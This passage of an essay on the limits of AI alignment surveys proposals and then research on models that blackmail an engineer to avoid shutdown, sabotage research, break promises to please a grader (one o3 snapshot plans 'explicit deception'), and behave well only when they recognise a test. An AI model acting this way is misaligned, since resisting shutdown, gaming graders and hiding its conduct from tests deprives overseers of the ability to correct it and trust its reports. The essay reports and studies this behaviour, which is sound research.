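Jaeger and colleagues hold that things matter only to living beings, which might suggest making machines more like living beings. Minai (2025) makes a similar proposal in *Bounded Alignment*. He takes animals as the model of general intelligence and argues that any AGI will need drives such as curiosity and self-preservation. But he worries that AGIs could have senses, abilities and needs so unlike ours that we would find them harder to understand than bats. He therefore wants engineers to make AGIs more like animals, so that people and AGIs can form a reasonable idea of what the other is thinking.

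Minai also wants AI systems to be taught values from the beginning, as parents teach children, in stages suited to their abilities. Developers usually train a model on huge amounts of data first and teach it to behave afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

Developers could test this approach, and it might work better than current training. But a training schedule is an algorithm, and a program that controls a body is still a program, so the theorem that rules out a general test still applies.

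The drives could also do harm. Minai himself lists dominance-seeking among those that grow out of self-preservation. Understanding an animal's motives doesn't make it safe either. A tiger is dangerous even though we know why it stalks its prey.

Also, an AGI probably does not need such drives. The agents that verified the xv6 operating system completed a long and difficult project without bodies or any need for food.

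### Consciousness as something to protect

Edwards wants AI to be conscious so that it can feel empathy. Tuning, Klajer and Hayot (2025), in an essay on aligning superintelligence, give consciousness a different role. They argue that any fixed set of rules will become outdated as new technologies appear, so an AI needs a deeper principle for revising them, much as judges turn to the purpose of a law when its wording doesn't settle a case. Their principle is to protect conscious experience, because a goal makes sense only if someone can experience the difference between reaching it and failing.

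Tuning and colleagues concede that the principle is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. A guest locked in her room is still conscious, so the butler would need further principles to let her out. It would also have to know which beings are conscious, and Tuning and colleagues acknowledge that scientists don't agree on what consciousness is. The proposal may be a useful addition to a specification of human values, but it doesn't avoid the usual difficulties of writing one.

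### Asking people

Keeping people involved in important decisions doesn't require a new kind of machine. If the butler is unsure whether a guest wants to be woken early, it can ask her. She doesn't need an oracle to answer, because what she wants is partly up to her. Her answer also gives the butler permission, which it could not get by predicting her wishes more accurately.

But people review decisions slowly. A supervisor who spent one minute on each decision could review 480 in an eight-hour shift. If a hotel chain's butlers made a million decisions a day, she would see fewer than one in 2,000. An algorithm would probably have to choose which ones she saw, and it might miss the decision that mattered. Minai expects AGIs to work in so many places, and so independently, that constant human supervision will not be feasible.

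Human supervision may not escape the limits on algorithms either. If the supervisor's judgement is computable, the theorem about verifiers applies to her too. If it isn't, someone still has to show that the non-computable part helps her recognise a dangerous decision.

### Larger groups of people and machines

Supporters of "decentralized collective intelligence" argue that adding supervisors one at a time cannot keep up with large numbers of interacting AI agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and the number of possible groups doubles with every new agent. These supporters propose networks in which many people and AIs share concepts as well as data and check one another's work. They hope such a network's problem-solving ability would also grow faster than its membership.

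The Busy Beaver Challenge shows what a group can add. Blanchard and colleagues describe a project in which hundreds of participants, most without an academic position, shared their deciders publicly and built on each other's ideas. Together they solved a problem that had defeated individuals for decades. At first, the group accepted a result only after a second person had reproduced it independently. Then a contributor known as mxdys released the Coq proof, which made this procedure obsolete. The group was very good at finding arguments, but a proof checker was better at verifying them.

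A network of algorithms can't decide any problem that is undecidable for a single algorithm. One computer can simulate a thousand others by giving each a turn, so it can compute anything the network can, only more slowly. If people could do something non-computable, a network might benefit from it, but so might a single supervisor.

Groups of supervisors also have more interactions to manage as they grow. In the sepsis experiment, teams of AI agents were less likely than single agents to test the whole program. Supporters of collective intelligence need to show that their networks would avoid such failures and that problem-solving grows as they hope.

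### Settling for bounded alignment

Minai expects even his own methods to fail sometimes, and proposes that people ask for less. He contrasts attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience and honesty, with those that make it useful, such as autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning. He argues that a robot waiter would need all the useful attributes to cope with unexpected situations, but that these would also enable it to deceive and disobey. He concludes that a powerful AGI cannot be perfectly aligned, even in principle.

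Minai's argument shows that people can't completely control an agent that acts on its own, but an agent can behave well without being controlled. Any human waiter could poison the soup, for example, and hardly any do. His stronger point is that an AGI's values may change as it learns, and that nobody can anticipate every situation it will meet. These are reasons to expect some failures, but they don't prove that failure is unavoidable.

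Minai's alternative is "bounded alignment", which he models on bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge look for a good enough option instead of the best one. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. He thinks we should expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

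This standard avoids the limits that motivated it, because it demands neither certainty nor universal agreement. The theorems about programs, proofs and voting do not rule out an AGI that meets it. However, "almost always" can still allow many failures. If a million butlers each make 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million is unacceptable, they will make 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day.

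How much imperfect alignment matters depends on which decisions it affects, and the definition doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from severe harms. We can accept imperfect behaviour from people and dogs partly because one person or dog can usually do only limited damage. Minai recognises that this may not hold for AGIs. He writes that if they become much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. An AGI with that much power would need a far stricter standard for severe harms than for ordinary mistakes.

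## Which premises can be tested, and what tests show

Some premises in the arguments about alignment are theorems, some are philosophical and some are empirical. Observations can count only against the empirical ones.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned. | Theorem | – |
| No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own Gödel sentence. | Theorem | – |
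| Behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. | Theorem | – |
| No fast algorithm can verify every neural network. | Theorem, if P ≠ NP | – |
| An AGI counts as aligned only if someone can guarantee that it is. | Philosophical | – |
| Nothing can matter to an algorithm. | Philosophical | – |
| No algorithm can be conscious. | Philosophical | – |
| Human brains use a process that no computer can simulate. | Empirical | A well-supported theory of the brain whose predictions a computer can calculate |
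| Proving that a large language model is safe takes too much computation. | Empirical | Such a proof |
| Algorithms cannot handle ill-defined problems. | Empirical | AI agents that handle them as reliably as people do |
| No program can learn to judge unfamiliar moral cases. | Empirical | A model whose verdicts on new and reworded cases are as good as those of thoughtful people |
| Self-sufficient machines will change in harmful ways that they cannot correct. | Empirical | Machines that keep finding and correcting such changes over many generations |
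| Values that training instils will not hold in new situations. | Empirical | Good behaviour in situations unlike the training, where the AI sees no sign of a test |

Some premises are hard to classify as testable or untestable. The claim that a machine without feelings will eventually treat people badly looks empirical because it is about behaviour, but nobody could test it without knowing which machines have feelings.

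The last premise in the table matters most for the AI that companies are building now. Language models already contain a lot of information about human values, but no theorem settles whether training can make them act on it in new situations.

### Training a model to give advice

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which language models from several companies worked as agents in fictional organisations. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues used similar tests in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) to find out which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They experimented on older Claude models whose initial training ended before the tests were published and so could not have included descriptions of them.

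Each test gave the model a chance to advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took it 22% of the time on average. The researchers then generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the chance, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to be honest and respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The model also resisted in these responses, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

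Training on a very different set of examples also brought the rate down to about 1%. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training changed how the model itself acted. The set contained 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as much data.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. A Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

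The advice also helped more on a broader assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the tests raised the test scores but didn't improve the model's behaviour much elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through a later stage of training.

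These results count against the claim that alignment training never carries over, but the training also falls short. A model that blackmails someone 19% of the time is still dangerous. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had apparently learned to describe a character without fully adopting it.

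### Does the improvement spread?

OpenAI found similar effects with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Its researchers rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic conversations about health, science, education and other subjects. They then tested the models on more than 50 other benchmarks. The models scored higher on over 80% of these than a model given the same amount of other training, and the improvements persisted when users tried to undo them.

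Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The effects were much weaker with two other models. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gives a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had by then used the methods from Kutasov's study on every new production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried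 to cover up forbidden actions.

The findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the effects of much alignment training stay narrow. Together they suggest that generalisation isn't automatic and depends heavily on what developers train models on. This doesn't look like a fixed limit on algorithms.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also spread bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including a recommendation that AI enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model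 seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write such code.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same pattern later that year in more realistic training. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, and its behaviour then got worse in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. But in 2026 Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can hide such misalignment instead of removing it, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

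Kutasov and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the opposite direction. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour even more when they put an instruction to stop at nothing in front of the examples. Perhaps behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of a good character.

These experiments are strong evidence that training can teach more than narrow habits. Alignment is still difficult because developers have to anticipate what else a model will infer from each example. For instance, rewarding the robot butler for tricking a careless inspector may also teach it to deceive people in other situations.

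### Doing what the grader rewards

A model may behave well in training because it has good values, or because it has worked out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the difference. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

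Researchers call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but spun in circles instead, hacking its reward without any concept of what a reward was. A model might also seek reward while behaving as intended, for example if it avoids cheating on a programming task only because it expects a grader to notice.

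A reward-seeker and an aligned model can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because the model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or suspected a test.

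They applied the method to snapshots from different stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. These are the percentages of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
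|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. In one transcript, the late snapshot wrote that the leadership wanted honesty but that the grader would only run tests on the code. It then chose to make the promise and break it, a plan it called "explicit deception". The pattern was similar in a second honesty test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator.

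The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text in a program. Over four snapshots of the model and 14 coding tests, it increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on only some of the tests. Its choices among those other three changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

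To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party and tried to detect which one. The method worked in most cases, though models trained to please users sometimes still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also examined two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. After this training, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

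The main finding still comes from one training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. It may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that the method can miss reward-seeking in an unfamiliar model if the invented documents don't suit it.

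### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favours thinking about reward over habits that happen to earn it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it was very rare at the start.

Suppose a robot butler trains for 10,000 days. In a single hotel, it might learn to leave a mint on every pillow because the inspector likes mints, and this habit could please the inspector on all 10,000 days. If it spends 100 days in each of 100 hotels whose inspectors like different things, leaving mints pleases the inspector on only 100 days, but finding out what the inspector likes and doing that works in every hotel.

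Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers have checked it in experiments. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

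A butler can also score well with inspectors by serving guests well. If every inspector rewarded only good service, a butler that cared about guests would score as well as one that studied inspectors. The one that studied inspectors gains an advantage when they reward something else, such as a room that looks clean but isn't. This may explain why variety can be both dangerous and useful. In Kutasov's study, adding more varied instructions and tools the model never needed to its safety exercises made it improve faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

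More training won't necessarily remove reward-seeking once it exists. If developers penalize a reward-seeking model for breaking a promise, it may learn only that this grader penalizes broken promises. Its scores will then improve, and the developers may be unable to tell from the scores that its goal hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise tests

Reward-seeking matters more if a model can detect when it is being graded. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that language models can often detect when they are being tested, and Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues found that this ability grows predictably with the size of open models. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 had to choose between the user's preferred coding style and the grader's. It treated the choice as a test and used the user's style. A researcher who looked only at the code would have concluded that the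 model prioritized the user's preference.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always include its suspicions. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Lindsey adds that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

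Suppose the robot butler recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but does something harmful 1% of the time in all other situations. In 1,000 tests, it will fail to recognise about 100 and do harm in about one of those. The hotel will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, but the true rate with guests will be 1%, ten times as high. Running a million tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.1%.

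Agarwal argued that a limited number of tests can't separate aligned from misaligned systems. The argument's weakness was that the systems had to differ exactly where nobody had tested. A model that recognises tests makes this likely, because it can behave well in every situation that looks like a test and badly in some that don't. Adding more tests that the model recognises won't reveal the bad behaviour. This problem doesn't depend on a theorem, and it applies even to a small system with a finite number of inputs if nobody has time to try them all.

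People also behave differently when they expect to be tested. Restaurant kitchens tend to be cleaner when the staff expect an inspector, which is why inspectors arrive unannounced. Developers can similarly make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations, or they can monitor the AI while people use it. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has identified a test, or alter its internal activity so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. Højmark's method avoids putting the crucial information in the prompt, but the researchers are unsure whether it will keep working. A more capable model might detect the change to its beliefs.

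A model that could never rule out that it was being tested would have an incentive to behave well all the time, but only while the results could still affect whether it achieves its goals. A model that had taken control from its testers, for example, would no longer have that incentive.

### What a failure or a success can show

A failed attempt at alignment is evidence that alignment isn't easy, but it is weak evidence about whether alignment is hard or impossible. Suppose someone considers "easy", "hard" and "impossible" equally likely. She thinks a first attempt would fail 10% of the time if alignment is easy, 90% of the time if it is hard, and always if it is impossible. After one failure, she should put the probabilities at 5%, 45% and 50%, which leaves "hard" and "impossible" almost equally likely.

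Repeated failures would further support the view that alignment is unsolvable, but only if the attempts tested different approaches. Training on 10,000 good examples left Sonnet 4 misbehaving 15% of the time, but the rate fell to 1% after the researchers changed the examples. The first result alone could have suggested that training doesn't work.

The success of the advice experiment refutes the claim that training can never improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, but not the prediction that alignment will fail in a much more capable system or in situations that no experiment has yet reproduced. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes both successes and failures seriously. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

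Neither result shows whether safety can be guaranteed. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say that this doesn't guarantee its safety in all situations. A good record in tests may be enough for an office assistant, but not for an AI that could do irreversible harm with a single decision. And if a model fails half of its tests, engineers may still be able to build a different model and prove that the new one is safe.

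Researchers could learn more by tracking failure rates as models become more capable. If alignment is hard but possible, better methods should keep reducing failures, including in tests that nobody trained the models to pass and that the models don't recognise as tests. If failures stopped falling however much the methods improved, that would support the pessimists' view. Even then, the cause might be something all the methods so far had in common, such as reliance on graders that models can learn to please.
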